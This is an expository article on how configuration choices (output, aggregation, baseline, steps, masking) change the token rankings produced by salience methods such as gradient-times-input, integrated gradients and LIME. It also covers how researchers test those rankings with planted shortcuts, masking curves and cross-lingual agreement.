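# How settings change the token rankings of gradient-times-input, integrated gradients and LIME

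## What salience methods compute and which settings they leave open

A salience method, also called a feature attribution method, scores each word or word piece of a text by how much it mattered to one prediction of a model. Developers of text classifiers use the scores to check what a model relies on, and software usually displays them as coloured highlights over the text. There are many such methods, and their scores for the same prediction can differ greatly.

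*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applies four common methods to a BERT model's prediction for one film review from SST2, a standard collection of short reviews labelled positive or negative. The word "eastwood" got the highest score from the gradient norm, the lowest from gradient-times-input and LIME, and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer who suspects that the model ties particular names to a label could not tell from these four results whether the review supports that suspicion.

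Filippova and Ebert (2022), who co-wrote the earlier paper, later showed what looks like the same example in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, a post on Google's research blog. There, LIME's score for "eastwood" is in the middle of the range rather than at the bottom. They do not explain the difference. LIME uses random samples and has several settings of its own, so either could have caused the change.

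The four methods disagree partly because they compute different quantities. The rest of the disagreement can come from settings within each method. A method produces a ranking only once all its settings are chosen, and a method together with those settings is called a *configuration*.

### From a text to a number

A tokenizer first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of rarer words. The model then looks up an *embedding* for each token, a vector of numbers that it learned in training. We write x_i for the embedding of the i-th token and d for the number of values in it.

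BERT, which Jacob Devlin and colleagues published in 2019, passes all tokens together through a stack of layers, and each layer updates every token's vector with information from the others. Its developers trained it on a large amount of general text, and users then train it further on their own task. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is an older design that processes the tokens in order and updates a running memory at each one. The BERT model that Bastings and colleagues used has 12 layers, 768 values per embedding and about 109 million parameters. Their LSTM processes the text in both directions and has 300 values per embedding and about 5.4 million parameters.

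At the end, a classifier produces a raw score for each class, the *logit*, which can be any number. Write f_c(x_1, …, x_n) for the logit of class c on a text of n tokens. For a yes-or-no task the *sigmoid* function turns a logit z into a probability:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A logit of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 3 becomes about 0.95. With several classes, the usual function is the *softmax*, which divides e^z for each class by the sum of e^z over all classes, so the probabilities add up to one.

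The last quantity to define is the *gradient*. If one value in a token's embedding changes by a tiny amount, the ratio of the resulting change in the output to that tiny change is the partial derivative of the output with respect to that value. The token's gradient is the vector of these partial derivatives for all d values, so it has the same length as the embedding. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that computing it takes one line of code in a framework such as TensorFlow.

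### The formulas and their open settings

**The gradient.** For token i it is

$$g_i = \nabla_{x_i} f_c(x_1,\dots,x_n)$$

There are two choices to make. First, f_c can be the logit, as written, or the probability. Second, g_i is a vector of d values, and a ranking needs one number per token, so a rule called the *aggregation* must reduce these values to one. Researchers have used the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values), the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) and the plain mean. Here, "gradient norm" means the result of either norm, which is never negative. The mean can have either sign, because positive and negative values cancel.

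**Gradient-times-input.** This method multiplies the gradient and the embedding value by value and adds up the products:

$$s_i = g_i \cdot x_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d} g_{ij}\,x_{ij}$$

Gradient-times-input takes the dot product of a token's gradient and its embedding, which fixes how the values are aggregated but leaves open whether to use the gradient of the logit or of the probability. The score can be negative, so the same token can rank first by gradient norm and last by gradient-times-input without an error in either. This can happen when the token's gradient is large and points away from its embedding, which makes the dot product strongly negative.

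If a two-class model has a single logit, where higher means class 1, a token that pushes the model towards class 0 has a negative score even when class 0 is the prediction. Bastings and colleagues therefore reverse some rankings, so that a high rank always means a push towards the predicted class.

**Integrated gradients.** A gradient describes a function only very close to the input, where the function may be flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this problem, called *saturation*, with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the gradient norm and gradient-times-input are both zero, even though only x could have raised the output.

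Their remedy is to choose a *baseline* b, a reference input that stands for absent information, and to average the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input. In practice one takes m steps along the line:

$$s_i = \left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_{x_i} f_c\!\left(b+\frac{k}{m}(x-b)\right)\right]\cdot(x_i-b_i)$$

Without an index, x and b are the whole sequences of embeddings. In the example, with the baseline at 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance from baseline to input is 2, so the score is ½ × 2 = 1, which equals the rise in the output.

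With enough steps, the integrated gradients scores of all tokens add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline, a property called *completeness*. If the sum is off, m, the number of steps, should be increased. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of this difference, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was so nonlinear.

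Integrated gradients has three open settings: the explained output, the baseline b and the number of steps m. Setting b to zero and m to 1 turns the formula into gradient-times-input, which therefore has an implicit baseline of zero.

**LIME** makes many copies of the text with random tokens masked, runs the model on each copy, and fits a linear model whose weights serve as the token scores. The user must choose, among other settings, the *replacement token* that stands in for each masked token and the number of copies.

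The choices multiply quickly. The table gives the number of configurations that Bastings and colleagues list for each method.

| Method | Can a score be negative? | Settings they varied | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Only with the mean | Logit or probability; L1, L2 or mean | 6 |
| Gradient-times-input | Yes | Logit or probability | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Logit or probability; baseline; steps | 8 |
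| LIME | Yes | Replacement token; number of copies | 6 for the LSTM, 9 for BERT |

That makes 22 configurations for the LSTM and 25 for BERT, from four methods.

### Sensitivity and contribution

The formulas differ in whether they measure sensitivity or contribution. *Sensitivity* is how strongly the output changes when a token's embedding changes slightly. *Contribution* is how much of the output the token accounts for, compared with an input that lacks it.

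Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two with a sum that anyone can check. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The gradients are 1.05 and 10. One more dollar in the second investment brings in almost ten times as much as one more dollar in the first, so the second ranks higher by sensitivity. If the person put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 to the final capital and the second $10,000, so the first ranks higher by contribution. (The paper prints $1,000 for the second contribution, which is a slip, since its own total is $115,000.) Both rankings are valid. The sensitivity ranking is useful for deciding where to invest next, and the contribution ranking is useful for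 explaining where the money came from.

Bastings and Filippova apply the distinction between sensitivity and contribution to text. The gradient norm measures sensitivity, while gradient-times-input and integrated gradients measure contribution. LIME also measures contribution, since its weights estimate how removing tokens changes the model's output.

Ancona and colleagues favour explanations that report contribution rather than sensitivity. They leave maps of absolute gradients out of their comparison on the ground that these cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. This is a reasonable argument against the gradient norm, but it rests on cases like the investments, where an input is an amount and zero dollars clearly means no investment. An embedding is not an amount of a word, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a vector of zeros is not a valid input to a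 text model, even though they recommend it as a baseline. Sensitivity is also hard to interpret for text, because a tiny step away from the embedding of "eastwood" generally leads to a point that does not represent any word. The theoretical argument for contribution is therefore weaker for text than for money, and the gradient norm did best on BERT in the experiments of Bastings and colleagues with planted shortcuts.

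The contribution methods also differ from one another because of curvature in the model. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so three procedures give the same scores: multiplying each input by its gradient, multiplying it by the average gradient along a path from zero, and setting each input to zero in turn and recording the drop in output. Ancona and colleagues prove this, and they observed the same agreement in a very shallow network for classifying film reviews, where each word contributed almost independently of its context. BERT is far from linear, and its gradient changes along the path, so the scores can depend on where the path starts and how many points on it are evaluated.

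### Faithfulness, plausibility and the top of the ranking

A set of scores is *faithful* if it reflects what the model used and *plausible* if it matches what a person would expect. Scores can easily be one without the other. Bastings and Filippova argue that a developer should care mainly about faithfulness, because the model may not reason as people do and the developer wants to find out where it doesn't.

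A ranking that puts "eastwood" last is misleading if the model has learned from its training data that reviews with this name tend to be positive. The ranking still looks sensible, because a name expresses no opinion of a film.

Readers can also mistake a flaw in the method for a flaw in the model. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. In "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", the method highlighted "charles" as a trigger for the class of yes-or-no questions. They took this as a sign of an undesirable correlation in the model. They may well be right, but the highlight alone cannot establish it, because an odd score can come from an odd model or from a bad method, and they stress how hard it is to tell these apart. Ancona and colleagues observe that judging methods by eye makes the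 problem worse, because people favour explanations that match their expectations.

For debugging, the order of the tokens matters more than their scores, partly because the scores have no common unit. A gradient norm is a rate of change, an integrated-gradients score is a share of a difference in output, and a LIME score is a regression weight, so a value of 0.3 from one method cannot be compared with 0.3 from another. Multiplying all of a method's scores by ten does not change the order of the tokens.

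The other reason is how people use the scores. Reviews in SST2 average about 20 tokens, and those in IMDB, a second collection of film reviews, are about ten times longer. With 200 scores to read, a developer looks at the highest ones and is unlikely to notice a token ranked 90th. This matters more when a shortcut (a simple rule the model learned from its training data that isn't expected to hold elsewhere) involves several tokens. Bastings and colleagues cite findings that BERT classifiers trained on IMDB largely ignore the text of a review when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" means little without the "10", so a useful ranking must place both near the top.

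Raw values matter for some purposes. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that estimates insurance premiums from a person's credit record, where one wants the attributions to add up to the premium. Someone looking for a shortcut in a text classifier doesn't need the attributions to add up this way.

### A survey of the choices and a checklist

The most recent attempt to put these choices in order is a survey from July 2026. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, draw on 105 works and sort salience methods by five specification choices:

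- the *value function*, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent;
- the *reference*, which is the baseline of integrated gradients;
- the *path* from the reference to the input;
- the *perturbation distribution*, which for LIME means how the masked copies come about;
- the *conservation rule*, which governs methods that pass a fixed quantity backwards through the network, layer by layer.

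Their main claim is that every salience method makes assumptions. They cite a study by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. From this they conclude that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. By that standard, the four scores for "eastwood" reflect the methods more than BERT.

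The survey ends with ten items, R1 to R10, that a study should report. Six of them concern the settings discussed here.

| Item | What to report | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | The model and the exact output under explanation | Logit or probability |
| R2 | What counts as a feature; whether scores are signed, absolute or aggregated | Aggregation |
| R3 | The baseline or distribution of baselines | Baseline |
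| R4 | The value function or perturbation distribution | LIME's masking |
| R5 | The path or sampling design | Steps and samples |
| R7 | The approximation budget, random seeds and uncertainty | Steps and samples |

The other four cover the method's mathematical guarantees (R6), checks that its scores depend on the trained model (R8), measures of faithfulness and stability (R9), and known ways it can fail (R10).

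Item R1 matters because two researchers could each follow a published definition of integrated gradients and explain different numbers. Sundararajan and colleagues defined the method for outputs between 0 and 1, which suggests probabilities, while Sarpong and Commey write f for the logit in problems with several classes. Stating the choice takes little space. In one of the survey's sample reports, for an image classifier, the entries are the logit of the predicted class, a blurred image as the baseline, and 200 steps, with an error below 1% relative to a run of 2,000 steps.

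The treatment of aggregation is less satisfactory. The five specification choices include neither the explained output nor the norm, and R2 groups aggregation with clipping and recolouring as something to state about scores "before visualization". But a norm and a mean of the same gradient can rank tokens differently, so the choice between them is part of the method, not the display.

Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. It also does not solve the developer's practical problem, because a study can report all ten items in full and still use a configuration that gives a low rank to the token the model relied on.

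## How researchers test whether a ranking is right

A ranking is right if the tokens at its top are the ones the model relied on. Checking this requires knowing what the model relied on, which is what people use salience methods to find out. Bastings and colleagues list the substitutes earlier studies used for this knowledge: human judgement, gradients, the model's internal representations, changes in its predicted probabilities, and simpler models that imitate it. Those studies recommended different methods.

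Bastings and colleagues plant a shortcut in the training data so that they know which tokens should rank highest. After confirming that the model has learned the shortcut, they check how high each configuration ranks the planted tokens.

### Planting a shortcut

The experimenter first decides what kind of shortcut to plant. The paper has three:

- *Single token.* The token #0 means label 0 and the token #1 means label 1.
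- *Token in context.* #0 or #1 determines the label only if another special token is also in the text.
- *Ordered pair.* Both #0 and #1 are in the text, and the one that comes first gives the label.

All three rules are deliberately about particular words, because a salience method can only highlight tokens, and a reader could hardly work out a grammatical rule from a dozen highlights.

To make a synthetic example, the experimenter draws a random text from a real dataset, inserts the special tokens at random positions, and assigns the label that matches the shortcut, so a glowing review may be labeled negative. These examples make each dataset 20% larger. Bastings and colleagues did not tune this figure. They wanted enough examples for the model to learn the shortcut, but not so many that it would get worse at the real task.

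They did this with two sets of film reviews, SST2 and IMDB, and with Toxicity, a set of Wikipedia comments of which 9% are toxic. One toxic phrase is enough to make a comment toxic, whereas a film review's label depends on its dominant sentiment. They used a separate BERT model and a separate LSTM for each of the nine combinations of three shortcuts and three datasets.

For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also put only one of the special tokens into some of the real examples and left the label unchanged. The model therefore sees these tokens in texts where they don't affect the label, and it cannot treat every text that contains one as a special case.

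Researchers then check the models on a test set in which every text contains the shortcut. A model trained on the mixed data should reach nearly 100% accuracy, while a model of the same design trained only on the original data should get 50%, because only the shortcut predicts the labels there. Every shortcut model scored at least 99.7%, and the models without the shortcut all scored 50%. Learning the shortcut lowered accuracy on the ordinary test data by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the three shortcuts.

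The checks show that the shortcut overrides the rest of the text, but they don't rule out some influence from the other words. A strongly worded review may still push the logit in the other direction. Bastings and colleagues also tried test sets in which the shortcut always contradicts the original label, so it has to outweigh the review every time, and got very similar results.

### Precision at k and mean rank

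The last step is to score the rankings. Let D be the set of synthetic test texts, K(x) the k planted tokens that matter in text x, and top_r(x) the r tokens with the highest scores. *Precision at k* is the share of the planted tokens among the k highest-scored tokens:

$$\text{precision at } k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{|\,\text{top}_k(x)\cap K(x)\,|}{k}$$

Here k is 1 for the single token and 2 for the other two shortcuts. *Mean rank* is how far down one must read, on average, to have found all the planted tokens:

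$$\text{mean rank} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\min\{\,r : K(x)\subseteq \text{top}_r(x)\,\}$$

The invented review "a #1 slow but tender #0 film" contains an ordered-pair shortcut. The label is 1 because #1 comes before #0, and both special tokens matter. Three possible rankings of the review's seven tokens score as follows.

| Ranking, highest score first | Precision at 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|
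| #1, #0, tender, slow, film, but, a | 1 | 2 |
| #1, tender, slow, film, but, a, #0 | 0.5 | 7 |
| tender, slow, #1, #0, film, but, a | 0 | 4 |

The ranking that starts with "#1, #0" is perfect on both measures, but the measures order the other two rankings differently. The ranking with #1 first and #0 last has a precision of 0.5, but a developer would have to read the whole review to find the second half of the rule. The ranking with both tokens just below "tender" and "slow" has a precision of 0, but a developer would find the whole rule in the first four tokens. If a configuration produced the perfect ranking for half of the test texts and the ranking with #0 last for the other half, its precision would be 0.75 and its mean rank 4.5.

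Mean rank depends on the length of the text, so a mean rank of 20 would be good on the long IMDB reviews but worse than chance on the shorter SST2 sentences. If n tokens are ranked at random, one has to go through (n + 1)/2 of them on average to find a single planted token, and 2(n + 1)/3 to find both tokens of a pair. The random scores that Bastings and colleagues included as a control fit these formulas. On IMDB, their mean rank was 120 for the single token and about 161 for the two-token shortcuts, with a precision of 0.01 or less.

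### How far planted tokens resemble real shortcuts

The planted tokens differ from real shortcuts in two ways. First, Bastings and colleagues added them to the model's vocabulary for the experiment, so BERT saw "eastwood" many times in its general training but never saw #1. This could matter most for gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, whose scores depend directly on the embedding. Second, the planted tokens settle the label every time, whereas the model has to weigh a name that goes with positive reviews 70% of the time against all the other words. Bastings and colleagues note that one could plant an existing word instead, provided that no example in the data breaks the rule.

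Each result in the paper comes from one checkpoint and one run, so it is unclear whether a gap of 0.03 between two configurations would remain after retraining. Patterns that recur across the nine combinations are more reliable, because each combination has its own separately trained model of each type. For example, the gradient norm had a precision of at least 0.87 on BERT in all nine.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, worked out more formally when planting a signal gives a valid answer key. The signal must do more than predict the label. They re-examined an earlier study's dog and bird pictures, in which each animal had its own type of background. A model could classify these pictures from the animal alone or from the background alone. The earlier study took the background to be the correct explanation, but nobody could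 know which of the two a model used.

They solve this by weakening the link between the original inputs and their labels. With two classes, they keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, then add an artefact, such as a watermark, according to the new label. Without the artefact, no model can expect an accuracy above max(r, 1 − r), which is 50% for r = 0.5, so any model that does clearly better must be using the artefact. The synthetic examples of Bastings and colleagues work the same way, because their labels are unrelated to the original text.

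Zhou and colleagues point out that a model can also use the absence of a signal. If only positive images have a watermark, the model may classify an image as negative because the corner is empty, and a salience method that highlights the empty corner is correct. The mixed data in the text experiments mostly rule this out, because ordinary reviews contain neither #0 nor #1. A model that treated a missing #1 as a sign of label 0 would misclassify every ordinary positive review.

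They then trained 100 image classifiers, each on two similar bird species and one type of artefact, with labels reassigned at random. In the 70% of runs that exceeded 95% accuracy, nearly all of the attribution should have fallen within the area that the artefact can affect. None of the five methods they tried achieved this consistently. The best was SHAP, which estimates a feature's average effect when it joins different sets of other features. When the area covered 40% of the image, SHAP put 69% of its attribution there, compared with 40% for a random map. The methods were also often better at detecting a watermark than its absence.

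All these experimenters knew what they had planted. As Zhou and colleagues observe, someone who already suspects an artefact can compare the model's predictions with and without it, and needs no salience method. The methods are meant for artefacts that nobody has thought of. Julius Adebayo and colleagues questioned this use in a 2022 paper, *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*. Precision at k can't settle this question, because it measures whether the token is near the top, not whether a developer would recognise it as a shortcut. In a ranking of the words in a film review, for example, a developer would notice "#1" but could easily overlook "Eastwood" in the same position.

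### Hybrid documents and subject-verb agreement

Researchers can also leave the words unchanged and use texts in which they already know where the evidence is. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) designed two such tests in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*.

The first test uses hybrid documents, made by splitting documents into sentences, shuffling the sentences and joining them ten at a time. The original documents were posts from 20 internet newsgroups, which the model sorts by topic, and Yelp reviews, which it sorts by sentiment. If the model assigns a hybrid document to the electronics group, the word the method scores highest should come from an electronics post, and the method gets a hit if it does. Picking a word at random gets a hit about 20% of the time on the newsgroups but almost 70% of the time on Yelp, which has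 only two classes, so the Yelp test has much less room to separate good methods from bad ones.

The other test uses a model that reads an English sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above encourages", the verb is singular because of "link", so "link" should get the highest score. This tests whether a method can find evidence far from where the model makes its prediction. Always choosing the last word before the verb gives a hit in about two thirds of the correctly predicted sentences, so a method is only of interest if it beats that.

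Neither answer key is fully reliable. A positive review can contain a complaint, and most contain neutral sentences. In "few if any events in history are", the word "few" is a good clue that the verb is plural, but it is not the subject, so a method that picks it gets no credit. Poerner and colleagues acknowledge these problems and advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, but they argue that comparisons between methods remain valid. Those comparisons are valid only if the errors affect all methods alike. If the model relied on "few", a method that correctly picks "few" would score lower than one that wrongly picks "events".

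Different methods also did well on the two tests. A variant of LIME that the paper introduces did best overall on the hybrid documents but poorly on agreement. This variant runs the model on fragments of one to six words, so it cannot detect that a verb depends on a subject ten words earlier. The gradient norm did badly, especially on recurrent networks such as the LSTM. Poerner and colleagues tested only recurrent and convolutional networks, so their result does not contradict the one for BERT. In both tests, a method is judged on a single word per text, so neither test can be used to check whether a method finds all parts of a shortcut.

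### Human highlights and masking curves

In some datasets, people have highlighted the words that justify each label. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) used three such datasets in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, containing sentence pairs, film reviews and tweets. They went down each ranking from the top and, at each highlighted word, calculated the share of words so far that people had highlighted. They then averaged these shares. The average is 1 if all the highlighted words come first.

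Comparing a ranking with human annotations measures plausibility. An example from Poerner and colleagues shows how much plausibility can differ from faithfulness. The surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times in the newsgroup collection, 11 of them in electronics posts, so it is useful evidence for a model that a post is about electronics. One salience method marked the name as relevant, but the human annotator did not. Atanasova and colleagues found that high agreement with people and high faithfulness did not necessarily go together.

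Researchers tested faithfulness with a *masking curve*. They replaced the highest-ranked 10% of the words with a mask token and measured the model's performance, then did the same with 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%. If the ranking is good, performance should drop early. They summarised the curve by the area under it, which avoids choosing one percentage, and compared that area with the area for random scores.

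Masking tests are popular because they work on any text and need no annotation. They are weak when evidence is redundant, which Zhou and colleagues illustrate with a logical OR. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "wonderful", and either is enough for a positive prediction. Masking "superb" alone changes nothing, so the word appears useless. The prediction score drops only when "wonderful" is masked too, even though the two words played the same role.

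The larger objection is that masked text is unlike anything the model saw in training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, which never occurred in this training, so the model's prediction depends largely on its starting weights and training settings. Each word's importance is the difference between the prediction for that word and this arbitrary one.

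Hase and colleagues accept that the change in output when a word is masked is a fact about the model. They object that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, and here much of it reflects the random seed.

They also measured how much the type of masking matters. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa models (RoBERTa is a close relative of BERT) on each of two datasets. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and compared five ways of removing them. With BERT on SST2, replacing tokens with zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing the same tokens with the mask token, so the extra loss came from the replacement rather than the missing words. The least disruptive options were using the mask token and telling the network to ignore the removed positions.

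Their solution is to train the model on masked text as well, by adding to every batch a copy of each example with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random. This made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on masked inputs and lowered their ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average. It also changed which method scored better. One of their tests keeps only the top-ranked words and measures how much confidence the model loses, so lower is better. On a set of sentence pairs, Anchors, a method that searches for a small set of words sufficient for the prediction, scored 11.9 with the ordinary models, while LIME scored 20.0. With the retrained models, LIME did better, scoring 27.1 to Anchors' 31.0. This solution only works for people who can retrain the model, and the rankings then explain a different model, so it doesn't help someone who has to debug a finished classifier.

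Precision at k and mean rank avoid the difficulty because they only compare one list of tokens with another, which requires no masking.

### The baseline inside a masking test

A masking test has to put something in place of the masked words, and that replacement is a baseline in the same sense as the baseline of integrated gradients. The test therefore contains one of the settings it is supposed to judge. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that this can decide the outcome even for a linear model,

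$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

Their test replaces the features one after another, in the order of the ranking, and adds up the model's outputs after each step. This sum is the *Deletion* score, and a good ranking should make it low. Let u_i be the feature at rank i. If the replacement value is zero, replacing feature u_i lowers the output by its weight times its value, and the output stays lower in all later steps. The top feature therefore counts d times, the next one d − 1 times, and the last one once:

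$$\text{Deletion} = d\,f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{d}(d-i+1)\,w_{u_i}x_{u_i}$$

The score is lowest when the largest products w_i x_i come first. Gradient-times-input gives this order, and so does integrated gradients with a zero baseline, because the model is linear.

Now let the test add a random number between 0 and 1 to a feature instead of setting it to zero. On average this changes the output by half the feature's weight, whatever the feature's value was:

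$$\text{expected Deletion} = d\,f(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(d-i+1)\,w_{u_i}$$

The values x_i no longer affect the order, so the best ranking depends only on the weights, which are the gradient. (The paper states that the highest weights should come first. Since the noise raises each feature on average, the lowest weights must come first to keep the score low. The order still depends on the weights alone.)

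The two investments from Ancona and colleagues, which contribute $105,000 and $10,000 to the final capital, show the same effect. With the same model and the same two rankings, the better ranking depends on what "removing" an investment means. If it means setting the investment to zero, removing the first and then the second leaves $10,000 and then nothing, a sum of $10,000. The reverse order gives a sum of $105,000, so the contribution ranking scores better because its sum is lower. If it means taking out a single dollar, starting with the second investment lowers the capital by $10, against $1.05 for the first, so the sensitivity ranking scores better.

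The proof shows that a masking test cannot be neutral, because the choice of replacement partly determines which method wins. It does not establish which method is best for text. A token has a vector of values, and the gradient norm ignores signs, so the norm matches neither of the two optimal rankings.

Deep networks are too complicated for such a proof, so Picard and colleagues ran experiments on image classifiers. They tested more than 15 salience methods on ResNet50, a standard network, with replacements including noise, single values such as zero or the mean, local averages and shuffled pixels. The Deletion ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement. It was just as unstable for a vision transformer, an image model closer in design to BERT.

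The opposite test, *Insertion*, starts from an image made entirely of replacement values and restores the most important parts first. Its rankings were much more stable on ResNet50. But about 80% of the Insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data, so the stability may mainly reflect how the network responds to such images. No existing replacement both removed the information and left an image close to the training data. Picard and colleagues propose computing a replacement image that brings the activations in the layer before the output as close to zero as possible. This balances the two goals better, but the image must be computed separately for each model.

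They did not test text. Hase and colleagues found that, with BERT, the damage from removing the same words varied by ten points depending on what replaced them, which suggests that text classifiers have the same problem.

### Agreement between translations

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, wanted to test faithfulness without masking text. They start from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg's principle that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. A sentence and its translation are similar inputs for a multilingual model, and both are natural text.

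One study compared token scores for English sentence pairs with scores for their translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. The researchers trained two types of multilingual model, three times each, on English examples to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A separate program matched the words in each translation to the English words. If it matched "20 Uhr" in German to "8pm", for example, the researchers added the scores of "20" and "Uhr" to get one score for "8pm". They then computed the rank correlation between the two lists of scores for the English words, and averaged it over all sentences and languages to get each method's result. When they matched the words at random instead, the correlation fell to almost zero.

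The best method scored 0.7208. It multiplies gradient and embedding value by value and takes the L2 norm of the products, whereas gradient-times-input adds them up. A method that Zaman and Belinkov call layer activation scored 0.6965, higher than almost all the others, even though it cannot be faithful. In their set-up it is the length of the word's embedding, so it ignores the prediction and would give the same scores if the model predicted a contradiction or if someone had scrambled all its later layers.

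Under Jacovi and Goldberg's principle, inconsistent explanations are a sign of unfaithfulness, but consistent explanations may still be unfaithful. For example, embedding length could be stable across languages simply because common words tend to have common translations, if length depends on how common a word is.

Zaman and Belinkov also ran masking tests and a comparison with human highlights, so one can see how the embedding length fares on each.

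| Test | Best score of any method | Embedding length |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between translations | 0.7208 | 0.6965 |
| Loss of confidence when the top words go | 0.3160 | 0.3111 |
| Loss of confidence when only the top words stay (lower is better) | 0.2308 | 0.3209 |
| Agreement with human highlights | 0.655 | 0.437 |

Removing the top words also fails to identify embedding length as a poor method. Keeping only the top words does identify it, giving it the worst score of all the methods. Embedding length also scores well below the best methods when compared with human highlights, though that comparison measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Zaman and Belinkov criticise the two masking tests for a different reason. They argue that the methods' scores are so close together that noise from the unnatural inputs may hide any real difference. The standard deviations are 0.01 and 0.02,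 compared with 0.25 for the translation test. But a wide spread is only useful if it separates faithful methods from unfaithful ones.

The embedding-length result also casts doubt on the top-scoring method. The plain gradient norm scored about 0.57 in the translation test. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding before taking the norm raised the score to 0.72, but embedding length alone scored 0.70, so much of the gain may come from the embedding's stability and have little to do with the prediction. Embedding length would also be a good control in tests with planted shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues used random scores as their only control, and these cannot show whether a new token ranks high just because its embedding is unusual.

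## Turning a gradient vector into one score: norms, means and dot products

The best method in the translation test takes the L2 norm of the products of gradient and embedding values, and it scored 0.7202. When Zaman and Belinkov averaged the same products instead, using the same models, sentences and gradients, the score fell to 0.0588.

### Five rules and one example

For a token with gradient g and embedding x, each with d values, the common rules are:

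$$\begin{aligned}
\text{L1 norm} &= \sum_{j=1}^{d}|g_j| \\
\text{L2 norm} &= \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} g_j^2} \\
\text{signed mean} &= \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} g_j \\
\text{dot product} &= \sum_{j=1}^{d} g_j x_j \\
\text{element-wise norm} &= \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} (g_j x_j)^2}
\end{aligned}$$

The dot product is ordinary gradient-times-input. The element-wise norm uses the same products g_j x_j but takes their length instead of their sum.

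Three invented tokens with two values per embedding are enough to get four different rankings.

| Token | Gradient | Embedding | L1 norm | L2 norm | Signed mean | Dot product | Element-wise norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −3) | (1, 1) | 6 | 4.24 | 0 | 0 | 4.24 |
| B | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| C | (1, 0) | (−4, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −4 | 4 |
| Ranking | | | A, B, C | A, B, C | B, C, A | B, A, C | A, C, B |

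Token A has the largest gradient, so both norms rank it first. But the gradient's two values have opposite signs, so they cancel in the signed mean and in the dot product. Token C has a small gradient but a long embedding that points in the opposite direction, so its dot product is strongly negative and ranks C last. The element-wise norm ignores the sign and ranks C just behind A.

The L1 and L2 norms agree here, but they can rank tokens differently. A gradient of (2, 2) has an L1 norm of 4 and an L2 norm of 2.83, while (3, 0) has 3 for both. L1 therefore ranks (2, 2) higher, while L2 ranks (3, 0) higher because squaring gives extra weight to large values. With d values, the L1 norm can be anything from one to √d times the L2 norm, and for BERT's 768 values √d is about 28.

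In practice, the L1 and L2 rankings differ little, although they could differ a lot. If the gradients of all tokens are spread over their components in a similar way, L1 is roughly the same multiple of L2 for every token and the rankings match. Bastings and colleagues found no difference between the two norms on BERT. On their LSTM, the precision differed by at most 0.01 in eight of nine combinations of shortcut and dataset. The exception was the single-token shortcut in Toxicity, where the precision was 0.29 for L1 and 0.37 for L2.

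### What each rule measures

Each rule describes how the output responds to some small change in the embedding:

- The L2 norm is the fastest rate at which the output can rise when the embedding moves a short distance in any direction.
- The L1 norm is the fastest rate when every value may move by the same small amount, up or down.
- The signed mean is proportional to the effect of raising all values by the same amount.
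- The dot product is the effect of stretching the embedding, and so a rough estimate of how far the output would drop if the embedding shrank to zero.
- The element-wise norm resembles the L2 norm, except that each value moves in proportion to its current size.

The estimate behind the dot product treats the model as linear near the input. The *attribution algorithms* documentation for Captum, a PyTorch library of salience methods, also describes gradients as the coefficients of a linear approximation to the network, with absolute values that can represent importance.

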